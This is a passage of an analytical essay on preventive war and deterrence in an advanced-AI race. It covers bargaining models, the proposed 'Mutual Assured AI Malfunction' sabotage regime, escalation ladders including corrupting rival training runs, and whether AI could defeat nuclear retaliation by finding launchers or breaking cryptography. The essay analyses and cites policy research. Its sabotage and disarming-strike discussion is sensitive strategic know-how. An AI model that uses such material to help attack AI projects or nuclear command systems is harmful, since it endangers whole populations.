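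Waiting may not be worse than attacking. A government that waits can still steal the technology, develop its own or negotiate. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage would make any lead in AI short-lived. But a government that attacks may cause the disaster it wanted to avoid, because a general war could destroy it as surely as a hostile superintelligence could.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar overall view. They consider three ways a preventive war might begin and judge its probability to be low in absolute terms. RAND published a later version, which Clark (2025) quotes at length in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*. According to that version, the risk depends on what shift in power a government expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost,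 and whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable anyway. The risk is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

They also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. The bargaining model offers an explanation. A state that alone has advanced AI is the declining state in the model, because it will be weaker once others have it too. If its chance of winning is 0.8 today and will be 0.5 when the rival catches up, the left side of the formula is 0.35, almost three times the 0.12 needed for war. Its lead may also make an attack less damaging to itself and more likely to succeed. A state that is behind has to attack while it is weaker,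 and may find that the leader's AI is already defending the target.

### Cases in which governments held back

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep that monopoly. In 1953 President Eisenhower was still considering preventive war. In a letter to his secretary of state, which Powell quotes, he worried that the cost of staying ready to retaliate at a moment's notice, if it continued indefinitely, "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start the war at the best available moment.

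Eisenhower's reasoning differs from the model above because he worried about the permanent expense of deterrence as well as Soviet growth. Powell treats that expense as a separate cause of war. In the earlier example, a state that held half the prize would get 0.3 a year from fighting, so it would prefer war if deterring its rival cost more than 0.2 a year. An open-ended AI race could create the same temptation, even if neither side expected to fall behind.

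In 1963 and 1964, American officials also studied attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about joint action. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb the next month.

These cases suggest that governments are reluctant to start preventive wars even when they are much stronger than the rival and expect to lose an important advantage. They also count somewhat against Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies, since the United States let the most valuable military monopoly in history lapse. But neither the Soviet nor the Chinese bomb threatened to leave the United States defenceless. It would be less likely to win a war, but its chances would stay well above zero, and it could expect to deter both countries. A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive strategic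 advantage would expect to have little chance of winning a later war and no reliable way to deter the rival.

Governments have not always held back. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it would be able to press harder in the Balkans, where its policy threatened the stability of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise not to do so would have been worthless, and nobody proposed one. Yet Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way. The fear made them more willing to take risks in a crisis that had begun for other reasons. The same could easily happen with AI. A government that would never attack a data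 centre outside a crisis might take more risks in a confrontation over Taiwan if it thought its position was about to collapse.

### Making an attack less attractive

Karl Mueller's chapter in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues sorts the ways of averting an attack on an AI programme into denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means making the attack likely to fail, for instance by hiding and hardening facilities. Punishment means threatening to retaliate. Reassurance means making peace more attractive to the would-be attacker, perhaps by being open about the programme or sharing some of the technology. All three depend on what the rival's leaders believe, even if they are wrong about what AI can do.

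Denial works whatever the rival thinks of the leader's intentions. The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that no single site is indispensable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy based on resilience, which they prefer to trying to win the race or slow it down. But hidden facilities make the programme harder for others to judge, so a rival may assume the worst. Hardening also takes time, which would give a government already thinking of attacking a reason to do it before the work was finished.

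Punishing an attack is harder than it was with nuclear missiles, because the victim may not know who carried out an act of sabotage or a cyberattack, though the source of an air strike is obvious. It is also hard to threaten war convincingly over a small or deniable attack. If the rival expects the leader to bargain as hard as it can later, the model suggests that making war more damaging will do little to stop a preventive attack.

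### Demonstrating restraint

Patell and Guest examine reassurance in most detail. They ask how the United States could persuade other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if advanced AI made it easy to do so. They answer the objection that their strategy, which they call restraint, makes concessions to adversaries by saying that it is meant to spare America a very damaging war. The United States similarly sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory during the Cold War.

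Much of their analysis concerns costly signals, actions whose drawbacks for a government either reveal its intentions or change its incentives. The simplest is a public promise. A government loses nothing by keeping it, but breaking it damages the government's reputation abroad and perhaps at home. Political scientists call this tying hands. It works well enough in ordinary diplomacy but is less suited to situations involving a decisive advantage, for two reasons.

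One problem is that the shift in power increases the gain from breaking the promise. Suppose the leader has promised its rival 0.3 of the prize each year. Once the leader has a decisive advantage, it could take that share for good. At the discount rate used earlier, this would be worth 3, or three years of everything in dispute. The leader would prefer to keep its word only if it stood to lose more than that by breaking it, and no ordinary loss of reputation is that large. An aggressive government could therefore make the same promises as a peaceful one and wait until it was strong enough to break them. Other states would normally punish it in later dealings, but they may have little leverage left. American voters might not mind much either, if the lie had been told to an adversary and the country gained by it.

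The other is that intentions can change. Standard models of signalling assume that a state's character is fixed, so a government that shows it is peaceful will stay peaceful. But elections replace leaders, and leaders change their minds. An adversary may also suspect that overwhelming power would corrupt leaders who mean well today, since none of them has ever had such power. Even perfect lie detection, which the essay on competition and war suggests as a remedy, would reveal only what today's leaders intend.

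In a foreclosure guarantee, the government makes it very difficult or impossible for itself to trample other countries, whatever it may want later. Patell and Guest discuss hardware that would keep AI systems from having certain capabilities, as well as more speculative devices that depend on future technology. They also consider writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. That would help only if the models followed the specification and nobody could secretly rewrite it, and foreign governments would want to check both. The leading country could also give away some of its advantage. Fearon notes that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, which reduced the motive for preventive war. Sharing chips or access to AI models could serve the same purpose,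 although a country that believed it was about to win would be reluctant to share them.

Patell and Guest admit that restraint would probably fail if adversaries were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to trample them. But adversaries are unlikely to be certain of either, and a small change in their beliefs may be enough to prevent an attack. In the earlier example, fighting was worthwhile only if the danger exceeded about 26 per cent. Suppose an adversary thinks the United States has a 50 per cent chance of gaining the advantage, and a 60 per cent chance of abusing it if it does. The danger is 30 per cent. If American restraint lowers the chance of abuse to 50 per cent, the danger falls to 25 per cent and the adversary no longer has a reason to attack. It may still be afraid, and would probably keep racing to catch up.

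## Sabotage of rival AI projects as a form of deterrence

A government that fears a rival's AI programme but does not want a war could try to sabotage the programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds.

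The sabotage would come in steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. A rival might start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training of a new AI system, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres and power stations. If those failed, it could attack targets unrelated to AI. Delaney's longer list in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes assassinating researchers and detonating nuclear weapons high above a country to destroy its electronics. Starting with the mildest steps gives the target a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether it needs to do more.

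### Whether MAIM already exists

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that MAIM is the default, so governments will behave this way even if nobody adopts it as a policy. No state could trust a rival that alone had superintelligence. If the rival lost control of it, everyone would be in danger, so even the rival's allies would have reason to object. Governments also have the means to act. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

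So far, governments do not seem to be acting on this logic. Mazarr reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most accounts of Chinese official thinking suggest that Beijing sees a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In a 2026 statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues, President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and promised that America would keep its lead. A leader who expected sabotage would probably be less open about wanting to win. The claim that MAIM is the default is therefore better read as a prediction about what will happen once superintelligence looks close.

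Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps, taking the United States as the leader, and guesses the probability of each. There is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China will sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent.

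### Making sabotage predictable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to change the default because frightened governments might attack too early or too hard. They recommend that states discuss in advance which projects would provoke sabotage and how they would escalate. They also recommend that states build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill few people, and develop ways to check what a rival's data centres are doing, including AI-assisted inspections.

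They also advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The 1972 treaty on missile defences followed similar reasoning. Frelinger and Mueller recommend the opposite, building a programme that can survive an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM is needed only for some years, until states can verify one another's restraint.

### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

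| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To destroy the attacker's country | To disrupt an AI project, and perhaps to attack more widely |
| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| What counts as a violation | Launching nuclear weapons | A bid for dominance, for example by letting AI systems take over AI research |
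| Whether the target can recover | Hardly, if at all | Probably, in months or years |

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM makes the threat of one permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that critics are wrong to judge MAIM as a form of retaliation, because a state that expects to lose its project to sabotage has a reason not to start it, even if it would never find out who was responsible.

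Sabotage that ruins only the offending project is a fair response, but it has to be very reliable to deter. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) gives a simple general model of deterrence. A challenger gains B if nobody responds and loses C if somebody does, so it goes ahead if the chance of a response is below B/(B + C). The loss from nuclear retaliation would be so much larger than the gain from an attack that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter. With AI, the gain may be much larger than the loss. If dominance is worth 90 and losing the project is a loss of 10, sabotage must have at least a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. To bring that down to 50 per cent, rivals would have to threaten a loss of 90, which would mean attacking far more than the project.

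Another model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), suggests why someone might still want such a threat. In it, a nuclear first strike has probability π of disarming the enemy. The attacker loses I by striking and a further D if the strike fails, so striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If π is 0.9 and I is 1, the prize must be worth more than about 12 when D is 100, and about 112 when D is 1,000. In the model's AI race, by contrast, the size of a possible disaster does not affect a state's decision to race, because holding back would not make the disaster less likely. Fear of catastrophe would therefore not slow the race, and slowing it would take some other pressure, such as the threat of sabotage.

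### Judging how close a rival is

A government cannot sabotage a dangerous project in time unless it can recognise one. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the easiest things to watch, such as chips and data centres, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that had cost considerably less than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. The United States could miss the next such advance. It could also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and attack needlessly. Each government knows the other might make this mistake, so it may be tempted to attack first. In a RAND critique, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

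Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has this problem. Without MAIM, they argue, governments would know just as little about each other and would be more likely to panic. They are right about the ignorance, but a policy of sabotage also makes it more acceptable to act on a guess.

The proposed solution is more transparency, which states would obtain by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects if it refused inspections. David Abecassis objects in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that this is circular. A government cannot make a useful threat against dangerous projects until it can tell which ones are dangerous, and it needs the inspections for that. It could threaten something else that the rival values, but this would be blackmail on a much larger scale.

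Developments inside AI companies are making detection harder. Rendall and colleagues observe that coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. A company could get there gradually by giving its agents longer tasks and checking their work less often. It would use the same buildings, chips and electricity as before, so satellite images would show no change.

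Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model to show how little outsiders might notice when a company speeds up its AI research. The company divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer, all on the same chips. Suppose it raises the share for capability research from 50 to 70 per cent by serving fewer customers. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so the company's capability research would speed up by about 18 per cent without any new chips.

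Gan's example also shows how late the warning could come. In this imagined scenario, AI takes 18 months to progress from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field, but the second half of that progress takes only about three months. A government that waited until its rival was halfway there would have about three months to confirm what it had seen, choose a response and carry it out. Real progress could be slower or steadier.

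Spies inside a company could learn much more than satellites can show. Arnold thinks this favours China, because security at American laboratories is poor, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that can watch its own citizens more freely. But many Chinese companies release their models openly, which lets foreigners study them. If China does see more, MAIM would restrain the United States more than China, and the American government would have less reason to accept it.

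### Deciding what counts as a violation

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and a state could keep advancing without any one step seeming worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, consider this one of the main differences between mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and nuclear deterrence. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also see no obvious point at which to attack.

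Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human help, is a clear enough threshold, and that sabotage would obviously be justified at that point. Abecassis thinks it might be too late by then, because a recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that better monitoring would let states set earlier thresholds if it turned out to be faster.

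They also argue that threats can work without exact limits. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. If a state misjudged the limit, a small act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

But it is easy to refrain from attacking a power grid, whereas AI companies automate a little more of their research all the time for ordinary commercial reasons. They would probably treat an unclear limit as permission to continue. Abecassis therefore prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could see a violation more easily and would have longer to react. But such a limit would delay other benefits of advanced AI, which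 gives governments a strong reason to reject it.

### Projects that are hard to find or destroy

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might move their work underground, or train a system across many sites so that no single site is essential.

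Hendrycks and Khoja respond that dispersal and hardening take time and money, which a state in a race would rather spend on research. A state that went ahead despite repeated warnings would reveal that it was seeking dominance, and its rivals could then consider more serious action. However, a state that only wanted to protect itself might do the same.

Better computer security could also make MAIM more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is open to carefully designed deterrence, but warns that if AI projects could resist cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be much less stable. Delaney therefore lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity as a policy that a supporter of MAIM might want. That policy conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, because a laboratory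 that Chinese intelligence can easily enter may also be easier for criminals to enter.

### Sabotage that only causes delay

Abecassis doubts that sabotage can do more than slow a project. Developers watch a model closely while they train it, and if something goes wrong they can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only about 11 per cent of those it could have affected. In war games that Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

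Delay alone is a weak deterrent. In the earlier example, dominance is worth 90 to the state and sabotage reduces its payoff by 10. If sabotage only delays success by a year, and the state values next year's benefits at 0.9 times this year's, it can still expect 81 − 10 = 71, so it would go ahead even if it were certain of being attacked. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that even a state whose project would be destroyed by sabotage might as well continue, because giving up the project would leave it about as badly off as losing it to an attack.

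Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to carry on, because that state would have to spend money on defences and might choose less alarming methods to avoid provoking its rivals. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is only about six months behind the United States, so sabotage that delayed American work by even six months could eliminate the lead if China's own work continued. If both sides sabotaged each other equally, the gap might not change. Theft could be more effective than damage, because a rival that stole the leading model would catch up at once, at least until the leader built a better one.

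### Sabotage between nuclear powers

The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might fear such a response more than a possible American victory in AI. Missiles would be riskier still because, according to Delaney, China does not seem able to fire long-range missiles at the United States while making clear to the Americans that the warheads are not nuclear.

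Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that a government might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion happening in a rival's laboratories.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change. Few people in 1930 would have taken mutual assured destruction seriously, and governments may likewise come to regard an attempt to monopolise superintelligence as an act of war. Sabotage would then look like self-defence, and it could begin with small steps that left time to negotiate. But this works only if the target also sees the sabotage as self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States could instead threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, and hide those projects as well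 as it can. If it did, even a minor cyberattack could start a war.

The sabotage threats that governments are most likely to carry out are also the least likely to stop a determined rival. Threats of spying, theft and small cyberattacks are believable because intelligence agencies already prepare for such operations, but these would mostly just delay the victim. Destroying data centres might do much more damage, but a nuclear power could reasonably doubt that anyone would dare. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could still make a leading state more cautious, since the state only has to think an attack is possible, but it is unlikely to hold back a state that believes superintelligence is within reach.

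Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI, and make its infrastructure and society harder to disrupt. This approach avoids a standing threat of war and suits a world in which AI advances gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. If one country suddenly pulled far ahead, the other might no longer feel bound by its promise.

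## Whether nuclear retaliation survives advanced AI

A nuclear power can deter attacks on its data centres, and on anything else it considers vital, because it could still devastate the attacker. If advanced AI let one country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, the rival would lose that protection. It would then have good reason to fear an attack, and perhaps to strike first.

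### Why striking first can be tempting

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In a chapter of his 1960 book, reprinted as Schelling (1980), he illustrated the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

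Schelling found that these layers of suspicion do not build on one another between rational players who know the odds. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack h, suffering one −h, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side knows that the other may attack for no good reason, for example by mistake, with probability P. Attacking is then worth h(1 − P) and waiting is worth (1 − P) − hP, so waiting is better whenever P is below 1 − h. If h is 0.5, waiting is better for each side at any risk below 50 per cent. Each can see that the other is in the same position, so neither needs to fear that the other will attack out of suspicion. If h rises to 0.95, a risk of 6 per cent is enough to make both attack. A technology that makes surprise attack more rewarding therefore lowers the level of suspicion at which peace breaks down.

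In Fearon's bargaining model, a state can also buy off its rival with concessions, but every possible settlement leaves at least one side better off attacking if striking first, rather than second, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined war costs, measured as a share of the prize. A conventional war can meet that condition. If A's chance of winning is 0.7 when it attacks first and 0.4 when B does, and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize, striking first raises A's chance by 0.3, which exceeds the combined costs of 0.2.

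Now suppose that nuclear retaliation would cost the attacker ten times what the prize is worth. If retaliation were certain, combined costs would be about 20, which would remove the temptation to strike first because the gain in A's chance of winning can never exceed 1. However, these are the costs each side would bear as the attacker, and an attacker that disarmed its victim would escape retaliation. If a first strike has a chance π of disarming the victim, the attacker's expected cost is 0.1 + 10(1 − π). Even if striking first guaranteed the prize, the combined costs would fall below 1 only if π were above 96 per cent. If retaliation would cost 100 times the prize, π would have to be above 99.6 per cent.

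If A could disarm B but B could not disarm A, the model suggests that coercion is more likely than war. A could get 0.9 by attacking, whereas B would be destroyed if it attacked. B would therefore have to concede 0.9 of whatever was in dispute, so A might never need to attack.

### An index of first-strike stability

In the late 1980s Glenn Kent and David Thaler, analysts at RAND, devised a way to measure the incentive to strike first, which they presented in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*. They called a situation stable if neither superpower believed that the other had a motive to strike first. Their index divides what each side would lose by striking first by what it would lose by waiting for the other to strike, then multiplies the two ratios. A side's losses include both the damage it would suffer and the damage it would fail to inflict. The closer the index is to 1, the less either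 side gains by striking first. If each side would lose 80 by going first and 100 by going second, the index is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If going first cut each side's loss to 20, the index would be 0.04.

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) concluded that American and Soviet forces were not unduly unstable. It also found that simply reducing the number of weapons could make them less stable, since the types of weapon and the way each side based them mattered more. Schelling had given an example of why small forces can be a problem. Suppose a country needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker needs slightly more than 200 missiles if the country starts with 200, more than 800 if it starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800.

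The index gives losses of 8 and 10 the same score as losses of 80 and 100, even though the smaller war would be far less terrible. It also assumes that each side can estimate its losses, which AI may make much harder.

### How AI could help to disarm a rival

A government can protect its nuclear weapons by keeping them in hardened silos or by hiding them. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that technology was undermining both methods. Accurate warheads can destroy silos that would once have survived a near miss, and better sensors, with computers to interpret their data, can find hidden weapons. In their view, retaliatory forces were secure in the later Cold War because of the technology of the time, and governments should not assume that they will stay secure.

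Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, reported, probably correctly, that better missile accuracy had long since made silos vulnerable, which is why the United States, Russia and China put weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could add to the threat mainly by finding these hidden weapons.

AI looks well suited to finding mobile launchers. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview with two scholars linked to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Winter-Levy says that the United States probably collects more data on launchers than its analysts can study. China also parades its launchers through Beijing, so a system could learn to recognise them from the many pictures available.

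A mobile launcher can drive away while a missile is on its way. Geist and Lohn described a RAND model in which an attacker whose missiles took ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five of 100 kilotons, to be confident of destroying one launcher. Destroying 100 launchers would therefore take 300 to 500 warheads. If the attacker fired nuclear cruise missiles from nearby, one or two per launcher could be enough, and even conventional weapons might work if they could arrive within a few minutes. Conventional weapons would be more worrying because a threat to use them is easier to believe. However, the attacker would first have to move its weapons close to the launchers, which would terrify the other side. Geist and Lohn suggested that rivals could agree to keep such weapons at a distance and let each other check.

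Submarines are harder to find. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors and direct fleets of underwater drones. But radar is almost useless in seawater, and the ocean distorts sound and is getting noisier as shipping increases. Winter-Levy points out that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A navy could confuse a search by playing recordings of its submarines through underwater loudspeakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single boat would gain very little. Winter-Levy allows that AI might discover a detection method nobody has thought of. That possibility is the hardest to assess, and faster research makes it more likely.

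An attacker could also cut the weapons off from the people who can order their use. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think a cyberattack on command networks may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. No missile can reach a bunker 700 metres underground, but its occupants still need to send orders. Merely delaying those orders could be enough if the attacker used the time to destroy launchers and submarines. Governments have prepared for losing central command. A British prime minister writes a "letter of last resort" for submarine commanders to open if the government no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system that would pass the authority to launch to officers in the field.

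Finally, an attacker could try to shoot down the missiles that survived its first strike. Missile defence works badly against a full attack. If each of 100 incoming missiles has a 90 per cent chance of being shot down, about ten will still get through. But if a first strike has left the victim with only five missiles, there is a 59 per cent chance that none gets through. Missile defence is therefore much more useful to a country that strikes first than to one that waits. Kent and Thaler (1990) concluded in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that if either superpower built a nationwide defence to counter the other's missiles, first-strike stability would generally decrease.

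### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance of destroying them all is the chance of destroying one, raised to the 100th power.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
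| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

An attacker would need about a 99.96 per cent chance of destroying each launcher to reach the 96 per cent confidence calculated above. Few weapons are that reliable, even when the enemy does not interfere.

But the launchers' fates would be linked, so the attacker's chance of destroying them all could be much higher than the table suggests. The attacker would probably use one AI system to find the launchers, one network to pass on their positions, and missiles of one design. Any of these could fail everywhere at once. If all the failures in the 99 per cent row had a shared cause, the strike would have a 99 per cent chance of destroying every launcher and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. On average one launcher would still survive, but the chance of complete success would rise from 37 to 99 per cent.

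Shared failures also make a failed attack far worse for the attacker. If failures are independent, the chance that more than five of the 100 launchers survive is less than one in a thousand. If failures are shared, there is a one in a hundred chance that all 100 survive. Aiming more missiles at each launcher would not reduce that risk, because a second missile helps if the first missed by chance, but not if both are aimed at a decoy.

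The attacker therefore most needs to know the chance that the whole system is wrong, and it is hard to see how anybody could measure it. The attacker would learn very little about it from how often individual missiles hit their targets on a test range.

### Decoys, coin tosses and smuggled bombs

In a chapter for the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI is very unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right at the same time, including many that depend on ordinary hardware. No government could rehearse the whole operation against the real target, and a simulation would be only as good as its assumptions. Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the same point about testing malicious software, since a trial run inside a nuclear command network could start a war.

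The defender can also make its launchers harder to find, often with simple tools. It can build dummy launchers, hang nets over roads, and move its real launchers at night or under cloud. A commander can choose a route by tossing a coin in private, which no intelligence can predict without information it has no way to get. In a 2023 book that Fearon cites, Edward Geist argues that combining data from many sensors well enough to find every weapon may be a problem that no computer could solve, however powerful. Even if this is true, an attacker doesn't need a perfect general solution, because it only has to beat the particular decoys and routines that its rival uses.

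If hiding missiles stopped working, a country could deliver its bombs in other ways. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean on its own, apparently in part because of concerns about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a government might smuggle small nuclear devices into another country and leave them there, since smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Missile submarines could also patrol large inland lakes, such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy submarines could not follow.

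These options are a strong reason to doubt that AI could permanently disarm a nuclear-armed country, but they are less reassuring about the next few years. Building decoys, boring tunnels and developing new weapons takes time. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt. If it does, a country could be vulnerable for a year or two before its defences caught up. It might not know it was vulnerable, because a rival could start using AI to analyse satellite pictures without building anything visible. However, armed forces are slow to adopt new methods, and a leader who attacked during this period would be staking the country on a system that had only just appeared.

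The argument from testing is also weaker than it looks, because an attacker that cannot rehearse the strike can still practise finding its targets. It could try to locate a rival's launchers and submarines every day for years, and check its guesses against reports from spies or later photographs. After a long run of correct guesses, it might reasonably become confident that it could find them. The defender also has a testing problem, since it cannot try out its decoys on the attacker's secret tracking system. The attacker still could not test whether every weapon and communication link would work together on the day, or whether the rival would behave in a war as it does in peacetime.

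Fearon's conclusion seems right for a large and well-hidden arsenal. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of China's roughly 620 warheads would still leave about 31, and most leaders would consider losing even a few cities unacceptable. Small arsenals with few submarines or launchers are much less safe, as are those of countries that fall far behind in AI and are slow to notice.

If retaliation survives, a huge lead in AI would matter much less than many people expect. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with South Korea's or America's, yet nobody dares to invade the country. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk. The weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. AI could make a country richer and its conventional forces far better without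 changing this, although a stronger country might still seize marginal territory that its rival would not risk nuclear war to keep.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Fearon's main answer to cyberattack is to keep nuclear command systems off outside networks. This helps, but people still carry equipment and files in and out. It also can't cover every link, because submarines, and mobile launchers in some terrain, have to receive orders by radio or sound, and anybody can intercept a radio signal. Fearon expects that attackers could be kept out of these links by methods such as strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold.

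Recent discoveries are a reason to be more careful about the encryption. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had been there all along. The two companies did not name the algorithms and said the public was in no immediate danger. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers the discovery new and valid, and says it concerns algorithms now in use.

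There is no public evidence that the weaknesses affect any country's nuclear forces, but governments keep the details of their nuclear communications secret, so outsiders cannot check. The newer American standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to switch their own systems to these standards by mid-2027.

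AI had already shown some ability to find weaknesses in cryptography. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack threatened systems in use. A few days before the joint announcement, Anthropic also published a theoretical quantum attack on the replacement standards. The British agency said this attack did not endanger the standards (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

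No discovery in mathematics can help an enemy read a message encoded with Fearon's printed tables if the codes are truly random, secret and used only once, because there is no pattern to find. The tables have physical weaknesses, since a spy can copy them and an enemy that cannot read a signal may still be able to jam it. The case for secure retaliation therefore never depended on encryption alone. But it was too optimistic to expect any link protected by mathematics to be impenetrable, since experts had relied on the flawed algorithms without noticing the flaws.

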